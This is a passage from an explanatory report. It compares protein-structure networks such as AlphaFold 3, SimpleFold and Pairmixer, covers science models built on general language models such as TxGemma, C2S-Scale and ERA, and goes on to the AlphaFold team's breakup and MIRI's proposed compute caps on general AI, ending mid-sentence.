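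AlphaFold 3's developers added structures predicted by the older AlphaFold-Multimer to the training data, so that the new model would learn to draw disordered regions as ribbons too. This greatly reduced the invention of false structure in these regions. The program also ranks predictions higher when more of their surface is exposed to water, which penalises false compact shapes. The invented regions that remain usually have very low confidence scores.

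Dropping the built-in chemistry also led to errors in the predicted structures. Many molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which can have very different effects as drugs. AlphaFold 3 produced the wrong form in 4.4 per cent of PoseBusters cases, even though it received a correct reference structure for each ligand and the ranking penalised such errors. It also sometimes places atoms on top of each other, and in extreme cases whole chains overlap.

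Generating many predictions also doesn't solve the problem of proteins that change shape. Cereblon, a human protein that helps mark other proteins for destruction, is open when nothing is bound to it and closed when it holds certain drugs. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases, regardless of the random starting point. A diffusion model can in principle learn several shapes for one protein, but the PDB mostly contains static structures.

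### SimpleFold

AlphaFold 3 replaced the specialised structure module with a general one but kept the specialised trunk. *SimpleFold*, a 2025 paper from Apple by Wang, Lu and colleagues, removed the trunk too. (A different Wang led the Chicago contact-map study.) SimpleFold's network consists of standard transformer blocks like those in recent image generators, with no MSA, pair representation or triangle updates. The paper compares the amino-acid sequence to the text prompt given to an image generator.

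The network uses flow matching instead of diffusion. The training program mixes noise ε with the true coordinate x in a proportion set by t, which runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all data):

x_t = t × x + (1 − t) × ε

As t increases, the coordinate moves from noise to data in a straight line with velocity x − ε, and the network v learns to predict this velocity from the noisy coordinates and the sequence s:

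loss = average of (v(x_t, s, t) − (x − ε))²

For example, if the true coordinate is 2 and the noise is −1, the velocity is 3. At t = 0.25 the coordinate is (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × −1) = −0.25. Moving at velocity 3 for the remaining 0.75 brings it to −0.25 + 2.25 = 2. During generation the true coordinate is unknown, so the network takes hundreds of small steps and predicts the velocity again at each one. With bell-curve noise, flow matching and diffusion are mathematically equivalent apart from their settings.

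SimpleFold processes a protein in five stages:

1. ESM-2, with its weights fixed as in ESMFold, converts the sequence into a list of numbers for each residue.
2. A small transformer processes the noisy atoms, each of which can draw only on atoms in nearby residues along the chain.
3. The program averages the atoms within each residue and attaches the numbers from ESM-2.
4. A large transformer processes the residues, using ordinary attention along the whole chain.
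5. Another small transformer converts the results back to atoms and predicts their velocities.

SimpleFold's training still uses some knowledge of proteins. A second loss, modelled on lDDT, penalizes errors in the distances between nearby atoms. When Wang and colleagues left it out of the final training stage of a 700-million-parameter version, the TM-score stayed at 0.83, but the lDDT over all atoms fell from 0.77 to 0.71. They also trained on low-noise examples more often than image researchers do, because side chains need precise positions.

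The largest SimpleFold has nearly 3 billion parameters. The table gives average TM-scores on 183 proteins from CAMEO and 70 from CASP14. The ESMFold scores are slightly higher than those in Lin's thesis, partly because the Apple team used a newer version.

| Model | Input | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Alignment | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | ESM-2 | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion | ESM-2 | 0.837 | 0.720 |
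| SimpleFold, 700 million | ESM-2 | 0.829 | 0.680 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million | ESM-2 | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold comes close to AlphaFold 2 on the CAMEO proteins but is far behind it on the harder CASP14 ones. It is roughly level with ESMFold, slightly worse on one set and slightly better on the other. On proteins where an alignment doesn't help, it matches or beats both. Its average TM-score on 62 computer-designed proteins was 0.852, compared with 0.831 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.839 for ESMFold. All three did badly on 77 natural proteins without known relatives, scoring 0.43, 0.43 and 0.39 in the same order.

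SimpleFold has a simpler design than AlphaFold 2 but can be slower. For a protein of 256 residues, one pass through the largest SimpleFold takes about 1.4 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 31 trillion for AlphaFold 2, but SimpleFold makes 500 passes by default. On the same graphics processor, SimpleFold took 37 seconds and AlphaFold 2 took 8. At 1,024 residues, both took about 111 seconds. The 100-million-parameter version of SimpleFold is much faster on long proteins but somewhat less accurate.

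### What the generative objective adds

Two models in the same study give a cleaner test of flow matching. AlphaFlow and ESMFlow are AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold after retraining with flow matching, so they keep the original networks, including the triangle operations. Both became less accurate:

| Network | Original, CASP14 | After flow matching, CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.845 | 0.740 |
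| ESMFold | 0.701 | 0.627 |

Wang and colleagues at Apple attribute this result to the tests, which count only one structure per protein as correct and so favour networks trained to give one answer. That is plausible, though retraining a finished network may also have damaged it. Either way, the result supports the view that generative training is useful for something other than accuracy on single, stable structures.

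Image-generation methods help with proteins that have more than one shape. The Apple team generated five structures for each protein known to have one shape with a ligand bound and another without, and measured how closely the best of the five matched each shape. The largest SimpleFold model had an average TM-score of 0.893, compared with 0.864 for AlphaFlow and 0.856 for AlphaFold 2 with randomly thinned alignments, an older method for producing varied structures.

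AlphaFlow regained the lead when both models were trained further on computer simulations of moving proteins, doing better than SimpleFold on 10 of 13 measures of how well they reproduced the motion. AlphaFlow benefited from alignments, so this doesn't prove that the specialised network is better. But it shows that a borrowed training method can work well with a network designed for proteins.

### Where SimpleFold got its knowledge

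SimpleFold has a general-purpose design, but much of its training data came from specialised models. It was trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and nearly 9 million predictions by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. A critic could say that SimpleFold only shows that a plain transformer can copy AlphaFold 2, which is easier than learning to predict structures without its help.

Wang and colleagues at Apple tested this objection on the 700-million-parameter version. They trained it on experimental structures alone, then put it through two rounds of self-distillation, the method DeepMind had used for AlphaFold 2, on the protein sequences in their larger collection. The table gives average TM-scores:

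| Training structures | CAMEO | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental only | 0.785 | 0.606 |
| With its own predictions, one round | 0.798 | 0.644 |
| With its own predictions, two rounds | 0.805 | 0.649 |
| With AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold predictions | 0.829 | 0.680 |

A plain transformer can learn to fold proteins without copying a specialised one. Self-distillation recovers more than half of the benefit on CASP14, leaving a gap of about 0.03. Even this test wasn't fully independent of the older models, because the team had selected the sequences partly by the confidence scores AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold gave their structures.

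Every version of SimpleFold kept ESM-2, which is an ordinary transformer and so doesn't bring back the triangle operations. On several proteins where SimpleFold failed, it got the local structure right but put the parts in the wrong places. ESMFold, which also uses ESM-2, made the same mistake on some of them. The Apple team suspects that ESM-2 is responsible, and concludes that better protein language models would improve structure prediction.

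ESMFold and SimpleFold both received ESM-2's output and were trained on millions of predicted structures, so the comparison between them is fairer than the caveats suggest. ESMFold's training set included 12 million AlphaFold 2 predictions, more than SimpleFold used. ESMFold has about 710 million parameters, not counting ESM-2. At almost the same size, SimpleFold scored about 0.02 lower on both test sets, and it needed four times as many parameters to match ESMFold. This suggests the specialised trunk still had some value, but not much, although the smaller SimpleFold was trained on only about 2 million structures, which may account for part of the difference.

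### Keeping, simplifying and enlarging the triangle operations

Developers have a strong reason to drop the triangle operations, because the compute they need grows with the cube of the number of tokens. Doubling the size of a complex therefore takes eight times as much compute. Several groups have looked for more efficient versions instead of removing the operations.

Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues, at Genesis Research and the University of Texas at Austin, tested how much of the Pairformer is necessary. They trained three networks based on Boltz-1, all with the same alignments, training data and diffusion module. The first had the standard Pairformer. The second, which they named Pairmixer, kept triangle multiplication but had no attention in its trunk. The third had a plain transformer in its trunk, which updated one list of numbers per token and did not change the pair representation.

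At the largest size, the Pairformer and Pairmixer both reached a mean lDDT of 0.78 on 533 test structures, and Pairmixer took only 66 per cent of the training time. The plain transformer did worse at all three sizes that the team tried, even with equal training time. More specialised tests gave mixed results:

| Test | Pairformer | Pairmixer | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 antibody complexes, share roughly correct | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
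| 27 RNA structures, lDDT | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The plain transformer was about a third as successful on antibodies. An antibody and its target usually share no evolutionary history, so an alignment gives little information about where they touch, and the network has to predict this in other ways. On RNA, the plain transformer was slightly ahead. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues think this is because the PDB has few RNA structures to learn from, but with 27 test cases the difference may be due to chance.

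Pairmixer's trunk did as well as the original without attention, although a separate module had first processed the alignment and the diffusion module still used ordinary transformers. This suggests that attention was easier to replace than the history of AlphaFold 2 had implied. Yet triangle multiplication seems to do something similar to attention. Accuracy hardly changed when the team ignored the three-quarters of the pair table with the smallest values, but it fell rapidly when they ignored random entries. The operation had learned to concentrate on a small number of important pairs, many of them far apart along the chain.

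ByteDance's *SeedFold* (2025) widens the pair representation that Apple's SimpleFold removes, using up to 512 numbers for each pair of tokens instead of 128. Widening it improved accuracy more than doubling the number of Pairformer blocks did, and doubling the depth of the diffusion module helped least. Most of the gain came from the step from 128 to 256. According to the paper, the finished model beats AlphaFold 3 on most of the protein tasks in the FoldBench benchmark. The wider pair representation can't be the only reason, because SeedFold also had far more training data, with 26.5 million structures, all but about 180,000 of them predicted by AlphaFold 2.

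To reduce the cost, the ByteDance team borrowed linear attention from language models. Ordinary attention has to calculate a weight for every query and every key before it can use the values. Linear attention replaces the exponentials in softmax with a simpler function φ, applied to the queries and keys separately. The program can then multiply the keys by the values first:

φ(Q) × (φ(K)ᵀ × V)

For one row of the pair table with 1,000 tokens and lists of 32 numbers, each multiplication takes about 1 million operations (1,000 × 32 × 32) instead of 32 million (1,000 × 1,000 × 32). But triangle attention also adds a number for the third side of each triangle, which standard linear attention can't include. The team devised two ways to include it. One adds the third side separately, and the other uses it to strengthen or weaken each link. Their model with linear attention did better on ligands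 but worse on antibodies than the one with ordinary triangle attention. *Protenix-Mini+* (2025) describes a similar replacement and a form of triangle multiplication that needs less computation.

*Consistent Synthetic Sequences Unlock Structural Diversity* (2025) provides another small piece of evidence, from protein design. It describes a design model built mainly from transformer layers. Adding three triangle multiplications, with about 4 million parameters in total, improved every score, especially the variety of the designs. The developers made the operation optional because it uses so much memory.

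The triangle operations were still in use in October 2026, when *TurboPairFormer* (Ran, Lowman and colleagues, 2026) introduced faster code for training OpenFold3, an open version of AlphaFold 3. The code builds on FlashAttention, which speeds up ordinary attention by working on small blocks and moving less data in and out of memory. Again the borrowed method needed changes, because every row of the pair table uses the same third-side numbers, and training has to add up corrections to them from all the rows. On 16 Nvidia H100 processors, OpenFold3 trained up to 1.73 times as fast as with its own code. Ran and colleagues didn't test whether the operations are necessary, but they probably wouldn't have put this much work into a component they expected to be discarded soon.

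### What a fair test would hold constant

The SimpleFold and Pairmixer results seem to conflict on whether protein-specific design is still needed, but the two models perform different tasks. SimpleFold predicts single protein chains with help from a language model, while Pairmixer predicts complexes of several molecules from alignments. A plain transformer may be good enough for the first task but not the second, because most of the difficulty in predicting a complex is working out how the parts fit together.

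A fair comparison would train the competing networks with:

- the same input, whether alignments or a protein language model
- the same training structures, experimental and predicted
- the same training objective
- the same amount of computation, at several sizes

Comparing SimpleFold with AlphaFold 2 meets none of these conditions. The comparison with ESMFold comes closer, but the two models had different objectives and somewhat different data. Ouyang-Zhang and colleagues come closest, and their results favour keeping the pair representation and triangle multiplication and dropping triangle attention. But they didn't test a plain transformer with billions of parameters or train one on millions of predicted structures.

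Training on predicted structures also makes the test harder to interpret. If AlphaFold 2 made them, every network trained on them has indirectly learned from triangle operations. Each network could instead generate its own predictions, as in Apple's experiment, but then a better network would also get better training data.

The amount of data probably matters most. Jumper attributed AlphaFold 2's specialised design to limited data, and *SeedFold* gives a related reason for its large set of predicted structures: AlphaFold 3's diffusion module has fewer built-in rules than AlphaFold 2's structure module and may need more data. Retraining experiments by Ahdritz and colleagues also suggest that the more specialised design needs less data. Their copy of AlphaFold 2 scored above 0.81 on lDDT when trained on 10,000 experimental chains, while the 700-million-parameter SimpleFold scored 0.80 with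 about 160,000. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different CAMEO proteins and only the AlphaFold copy had alignments.

To settle the matter, someone would have to train a triangle network and a plain transformer on 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million structures and see whether the gap closes. If it does, protein modellers with plenty of predicted structures could take most of their network designs from image and language research. They would probably still need to invent some of their own for antibodies, RNA and drug-like molecules, where reliable structures are much scarcer.

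## Science work moves onto general language models, 2024–2026

ESMFold and SimpleFold reuse the trained weights of ESM-2, which learned only from proteins. Researchers have also begun to build science models by taking general language models, already trained on ordinary text, and training them further on molecules or cells. These science models depend on the trained weights that general AI research produces as well as on its published methods.

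Two scientific models built on general language models are TxGemma, which predicts drug properties, and C2S-Scale, which analyses cells. The largest version of each started from Gemma 2, whose weights Google lets anyone download.

### Drug properties as questions

Before testing a drug in people, chemists want to know whether it dissolves, whether it reaches the brain and whether it damages the liver. They have usually trained a separate model for each property. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025), in *TxGemma*, trained a single language model to predict all of them.

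The team at Google DeepMind used 66 public datasets from the Therapeutics Data Commons and turned each entry into a short text with an instruction, some background and a question. One question is whether a molecule can cross from the blood into the brain, and the model answers (A) or (B). The text gives the molecule in SMILES, a notation in which ethanol is CCO. If the answer is a number, the model chooses from a set of ranges. The team trained Gemma 2 further on about 7 million of these examples, going through them 12 times on 256 of Google's TPU v4 chips.

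The largest TxGemma model, with 27 billion parameters, beat the best specialist model on 26 of the 66 tasks, came within 10 per cent of it on another 24, and was further behind on the other 16. Each test question came with ten solved examples, chosen for their similarity to the molecule being asked about.

A comparison with MolE, a model built only for small molecules, shows where the language model is weak. AUROC in the table is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

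| Property | Measure | MolE | TxGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the brain | AUROC, higher is better | 0.903 | 0.908 |
| Blocks hERG, a channel that controls heartbeat | AUROC, higher is better | 0.835 | 0.885 |
| Solubility | Average error, lower is better | 0.776 | 0.907 |
| Preference for fat over water | Average error, lower is better | 0.406 | 0.538 |
| Speed of removal by liver cells | Rank correlation, higher is better | 0.456 | 0.260 |

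The two models have 22 tasks in common. TxGemma scored higher on 10 of the 13 yes-or-no tasks, but MolE was better on all nine that involve predicting a number. MolE also led on all seven tasks where the gap was larger than TxGemma's margin of error. TxGemma may do badly on the numerical tasks because it has to pick a range and write it as text.

The extra training made Gemma 2 much more accurate on these tasks but worse at general ones. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam covering subjects from law to mathematics, fell from 75 per cent to 54. The team also made a conversational version by mixing general training examples back in. This version scored 74 per cent on the exam, but its drug predictions were typically about 11 per cent worse. The most accurate TxGemma is therefore close to a narrow scientific model, even though it started from general weights.

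It is less clear how much TxGemma gains from the text Gemma 2 was trained on. To check for leaked test answers, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the model's internal representation of each molecule's SMILES string with that of its systematic chemical name. The two representations were no more alike than those of the string and a randomly chosen wrong name. If Gemma 2 learned something useful about a molecule from text that used its systematic name, TxGemma probably couldn't apply it to the SMILES string.

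Using a newer general model seemed to help TxGemma. Google's earlier Tx-LLM had similar training data but used PaLM 2, an older and larger language model. TxGemma beat the better version of Tx-LLM on 45 of the 66 tasks. The gain against specialist models was smaller, from 22 wins for Tx-LLM to 26 for TxGemma.

### Cells as sentences

Biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell, which gives them thousands of numbers per cell. C2S-Scale, developed by Yale University and Google, turns these numbers into a "cell sentence", a list of gene names ordered from most to least active. For example, a cell with activity levels of 210 for the gene MALAT1, 95 for B2M, 60 for ACTB and 12 for FTL would become "MALAT1 B2M ACTB FTL".

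A cell with levels of 70, 65, 60 and 55 for the same genes would have the same sentence, so the conversion loses some information. To recover approximate levels, the developers fit a straight line to the logarithm of each gene's rank:

activity ≈ a + b × log(rank)

*Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) describes the loss as minimal, presumably because activity falls with rank in a similar way in most cells.

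Rizvi, Levine and colleagues introduced C2S-Scale in *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (2025) because specialised single-cell models were hard to enlarge and could not easily use text. The team trained it on more than 57 million human and mouse cells. DeepMind had redesigned its network around protein geometry for AlphaFold 2, but the C2S-Scale team changed only the data. In *Teaching machines the language of biology* (2025), van Dijk and Perozzi explain that keeping the network unchanged let them use existing software and hardware for general language models.

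The developers and outside researchers differ on how well the model performs. In the documentation, *C2S Scale Gemma 2 27B*, vandijklab claims that the model surpasses both specialised single-cell models and general language models. *Towards Applying Large Language Models to Complement Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) describes C2S-Scale as competitive with specialised models such as scGPT but expensive to train. It also mentions another project whose language models, trained on cell sentences and with up to 13 billion parameters, still fell short of scGPT.

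Beating the specialised models may also be a modest achievement. *Benchmarking Transcriptomics Foundation Models for Perturbation Analysis* (2024), which appeared before C2S-Scale, tested how well these models represent cells whose genes or surroundings scientists have altered. The models did worse than the smaller neural network scVI and worse than principal component analysis, a statistical method more than a century old.

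Language models can also be slow for this work. The OneK1K benchmark left out a C2S model with only 410 million parameters because generating all the cells would have taken several weeks on one graphics processor.

C2S-Scale has also made a prediction that laboratory experiments supported. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few of the protein fragments that immune cells recognise. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes using the 27-billion-parameter model to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs. The aim was to find one that would increase the display only when a little interferon, an immune signal, was already present. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the drugs the model picked out already had some known link to this effect.

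The team tested one of the unexpected candidates, silmitasertib, on human cells of a type that was not in the training data. The drug had no effect alone, but with a low dose of interferon it increased the display by roughly 50 per cent. This is a success, but only for one drug in cultured cells, and the announcement doesn't say how many other candidates the team tried. Azizi and Perozzi credit the model's size, because smaller versions could not make the distinction, but they don't report whether a specialised model could have.

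### Software written by a general model

A general model can also help science by writing software. *Software Engineering for AI-Driven Science* (2026) describes agents that write and run code to carry out investigations, and in some cases choose the methods and interpret the results.

A well-documented example is Google's ERA (Empirical Research Assistance), which Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, built around Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model. A scientist supplies data, a description of the task and a formula for scoring the results. Gemini writes a program, ERA runs and scores it, and Gemini then rewrites one of the earlier programs. To choose which one, ERA calculates for each program:

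priority = r + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V)

Here r depends on the program's rank by score, and n is the number of programs so far. V counts the program and all its descendants, N is the sum of all the V values, and c is a constant that the team set to 1. The first term favours high-scoring programs, and the second favours those that Gemini has seldom rewritten.

Suppose there are seven programs, with r running from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The first program has two direct rewrites. The better of these is the best program so far, but Gemini has already rewritten it four times without producing anything better than the second-best program. N is then 17:

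| Program | r | V | Second term | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.00 | 5 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Second best | 0.83 | 1 | 0.29 | 1.13 |

ERA now prompts Gemini to rewrite the second-best program. ERA can return to the best one later, so a dead end wastes only a few attempts.

One test was batch integration, which combines measurements of cells from different laboratories. The software has to remove differences caused by the equipment but keep the differences between cell types. Aygün and colleagues ran ERA 87 times with different starting ideas and had it optimise each program on one dataset. They then scored the 87 programs on six other datasets from a public benchmark, and 40 beat every published method.

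The best program scored 14 per cent higher than the leading published method, ComBat. It used ComBat to correct the data before applying another published method, BBKNN. Gemini introduced this combination on attempt 429. When the researchers added the same correction to the original BBKNN by hand, its score improved too. Of the 40 winning programs, 29 came from runs in which the researchers told Gemini to combine two existing approaches. ERA's advantage here was mostly that it could try hundreds of variations on methods that people had invented.

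In another test, ERA produced a model for forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Its average error over the 2024–2025 season was 26, compared with 29 for the official combination of expert forecasts. But the experts had to forecast live, while ERA worked afterwards with data as they stood in May 2025. Public health data are often corrected later, which may have given ERA an advantage.

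The team also replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with other general models, some of them newer. The table gives each model's error on a flu forecasting task. For the middle column, each model made 1,000 separate attempts and the team kept the best one. For the last column, each model used ERA's search with only 128 programs.

| General model | Best of 1,000 attempts | ERA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 |
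| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 |

GPT-5 without the search did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash with it, so on this task switching to a better general model helped more than adding the search. On batch integration, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference. These scores come from the data that guided the search, so errors on new data might be higher.

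Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving predictive software from making scientific discoveries, which requires reasoning about causes and theories. ERA also needs a score that a computer can calculate thousands of times, so it could not work the same way on a problem where every score required a new laboratory experiment.

### Replacing a narrow model or calling it

TxGemma is meant to replace dozens of narrow models, but a general model can also call a narrow one when it needs a prediction. The TxGemma team also built Agentic-Tx, in which Gemini answers questions about drugs and can use 18 tools. Some tools search the scientific literature or convert chemical formulas, and others pass a molecule to TxGemma to predict properties such as toxicity.

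The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on the chemistry part of GPQA, a test of expert-level science, and on the chemistry and biology parts of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Version of Gemini | GPQA, alone | GPQA, with tools | HLE, alone | HLE, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro | 48.2 | 51.8 | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| 2.0 Pro | 53.3 | 62.4 | 11.1 | 14.5 |
| 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.7 | 17.9 | 20.1 |

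The tools raised scores with every version of Gemini, but upgrading Gemini from 1.5 to 2.5 raised them much more. The GPQA part has only 47 questions, so the last gain from tools is about one question. These are exam questions, and on HLE the agent mostly used its tools to search the literature. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether Gemini and TxGemma together would choose better drugs.

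If a general model replaces narrow ones, improving it can improve the science directly. If the general model calls a narrow one, a better general model can choose better questions and combine the answers more sensibly, but each prediction is only as good as the narrow model that made it, so somebody still has to improve that model. ERA differs from both because the general model writes narrow software that runs without it. A laboratory can use the combined ComBat and BBKNN program without access to Gemini.

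### What a developer can withdraw

If the owner of a general model stopped offering it, because of a halt or for any other reason, the effect on scientists would depend on which of these arrangements they used.

| What scientists rely on | After the owner withdraws the model | How it could still improve |
|---|---|---|
| A published method | Still usable | Anyone can develop it |
| Software a general model wrote | Still usable | People or other models can edit it |
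| Downloaded weights | Still usable on the scientists' own computers | Further training on new data |
| A model on the owner's servers | Lost | Only the owner can improve it |

Scientists can download both TxGemma and C2S-Scale. The team trained the public version of TxGemma only on datasets whose licences allow commercial use, so it differs slightly from the version tested. Agentic-Tx and ERA depend more on Google because they call Gemini on its servers. Their developers could switch to another model, as the flu forecasting test shows, but a downloadable substitute might be less capable.

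Structural biologists have already found hosted models limiting. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it did not release the weights. AlQuraishi told the biotechnology magazine GEN that researchers had learned a great deal by analysing where AlphaFold 2 succeeded and failed, and could not do the same for AlphaFold 3 without the weights. DeepMind made the weights available to academics later that year. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs has since announced a newer, proprietary model. AlQuraishi told Scientific American that it was a major advance, but that "we know nothing of the details".

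Downloaded weights stay the same until somebody trains them further. C2S-Scale's training data covers a limited set of genes, cell types and conditions, and its developers don't promise good results on others. Scientists who have measurements of those others can train the model on them, and earlier specialised training can reduce the number of examples needed. When Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained both TxGemma and Gemma 2 to predict harmful side effects in clinical trials, TxGemma needed less than a tenth of the 14,368 training examples to match Gemma 2. After a halt, laboratories could keep improving downloaded models in this way, but they would have no newer general model to start from.

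### The break-up of the AlphaFold team

While Google's researchers were building these systems, DeepMind was breaking up the team behind AlphaFold, its best-known narrow model. By July 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported this, most of the original AlphaFold authors had moved to Gemini or other projects, some had joined Isomorphic Labs, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company.

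In 2026, Jumper and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler joined "Code Strike", a team working on Google's coding models and trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, are following Jumper to Anthropic.

Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told the *Financial Times* that for nine years the company had organised its projects around "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. "The strategy has evolved," he said. DeepMind now also builds Gemini-powered systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

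A DeepMind spokesperson told *Scientific American* that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*). If so, the team began to disperse well before its members went to Code Strike, so the competition over coding can't explain all the departures. A loss of nearly a quarter of the authors is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people leave comparable teams in the years after a major paper.

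The outside scientists Scientific American interviewed were not surprised. John Moult, the co-founder of CASP, said that DeepMind had chosen a problem where success or failure would be clear, and had succeeded. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group helped develop the earlier methods of predicting structure from related sequences, said she would have done the same. Moult, too, expects little harm, because other groups have taken up the work.

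AlphaFold's results also remain available. Google DeepMind (2025) says more than 3 million researchers have used its free database of predicted structures. Open models such as Boltz-2 have come close to AlphaFold 3's performance, according to Scientific American. But outside groups can also change direction. Goddard (2026), in *Recent work Dec 10, 2025*, notes that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology team that developed Boltz has founded a company, and that it is unclear whether there will be a community edition.

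### General AI as supplier and competitor

The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* gives two readings of these events. AlphaFold may have done its job, leaving its makers free to do something else, or DeepMind, a laboratory known for science, may be reorganising around the same language-model race as its rivals.

AlphaFold had met the goal DeepMind set for it, and some of the people who worked on it went to other narrow projects, such as fusion and enzyme design. But Moult says related problems remain unsolved, and DeepMind could have kept a team on them. Instead, two of its leading protein modellers spent part of 2026 improving Google's coding models. They may return to biology at Anthropic, which launched a product for biology and drug discovery earlier that year.

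Money may have influenced the decision. Scientific American mentions reports that Demis Hassabis's choice to give AlphaFold away caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue. The magazine also reports that in August 2026 he agreed to step down as head of DeepMind and become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Competition for computing power is harder to document than competition for staff. *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？* (2026), from the Chinese technology commentary 字母榜, argues that companies from DeepMind to ByteDance are reconsidering which projects deserve their best researchers and most of their computing power, now that AI development uses so much of both. The claim is plausible because the chips that train a protein model can also train a language model, but the article is an opinion piece. No public figures show how much computing power DeepMind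 moved from AlphaFold to Gemini.

General AI work has given scientists useful tools, but it has also taken some people away from narrow projects, and the tools don't replace all of their work. TxGemma predicts properties such as solubility, C2S-Scale analyses gene activity, and ERA improves software for problems that already have a way to score solutions. None of them was built to predict how a protein changes shape.

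## What proposals to halt general AI would stop

A halt to general AI could take several forms. Governments could cap the computation used to train any one model. They could also ban research on better training methods and stop people from publishing it. The largest laboratories could slow or pause their own work. Some of these measures might barely affect a protein-modelling group, but others might require it to get permission before publishing a new attention mechanism.

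The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a detailed proposal that combines a cap with a research ban. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley whose staff expect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task, to wipe out humanity if anyone builds it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The treaty would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to agree to it yet.

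### A cap on training computation

Inspectors can measure computation without judging what a model is for. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. Their draft therefore counts arithmetic operations (FLOP):

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only methods on an official list |
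| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. The upper limit, 10^24, is slightly below the amount used to train strong models from 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations.

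In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also proposes hard caps on running models as well as training them. He would make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Developers of more limited systems would get some legal protection, and specialised systems would face lighter oversight. AlphaFold is neither autonomous nor general, so it would be among the systems he wants to encourage.

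MIRI's thresholds would affect the science models in earlier sections differently:

| Model | Approximate operations | Status if trained under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | at most 7.5 × 10^21 | Free to train |
| ESM-2, 15 billion parameters | 8 × 10^22 | Needs approval |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 2 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

These are rough estimates. The AlphaFold 2 estimate assumes that its 128 processor cores ran at top speed for all eleven days, so the true number is lower. The estimate for Gemma 2, the general language model behind TxGemma and C2S-Scale, multiplies its parameter count by six and by the 13 trillion tokens in its training data.

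Scientists could keep using Gemma 2 because it already exists. Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop people from using weights that are already public, so their proposal would limit further training instead. For a model of Gemma's size, 10^23 operations would allow training on about 600 billion more tokens, the first 60 billion without approval. That would probably be enough for a laboratory to adapt Gemma to new measurements of cells.

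The draft also allows exceptions. The treaty's technical body could authorise training for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that its director considers safe. These training runs could exceed the upper limit under supervision, and those between the two limits could get a presumption of approval. The United States and China could each veto an exception. A successor to ESM-2 would seem a good candidate, though its developers would have to wait for approval, which they don't need today.

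Another obstacle for new methods is that runs above 10^22 operations may use only techniques on the official list. The cap alone wouldn't stop a protein group from inventing a new kind of layer and testing it in small models, but the group would have to get the technique listed before using it in a model as large as ESM-2. It's unclear whether an exception for medical work would also lift this requirement.

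Groups with clusters more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities, though they could use them remotely. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. AlphaFold 2's processors had about the power of eight H100s. Ran and colleagues trained OpenFold3 on 16 H100s, which is exactly the limit. ESM-2's 512 graphics processors would be well over it.

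### A ban on algorithm research

A cap becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train now would take 10^24 / 3^5, or about 4 × 10^21, in five years, and anyone could then train it without approval. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

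Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts research on:

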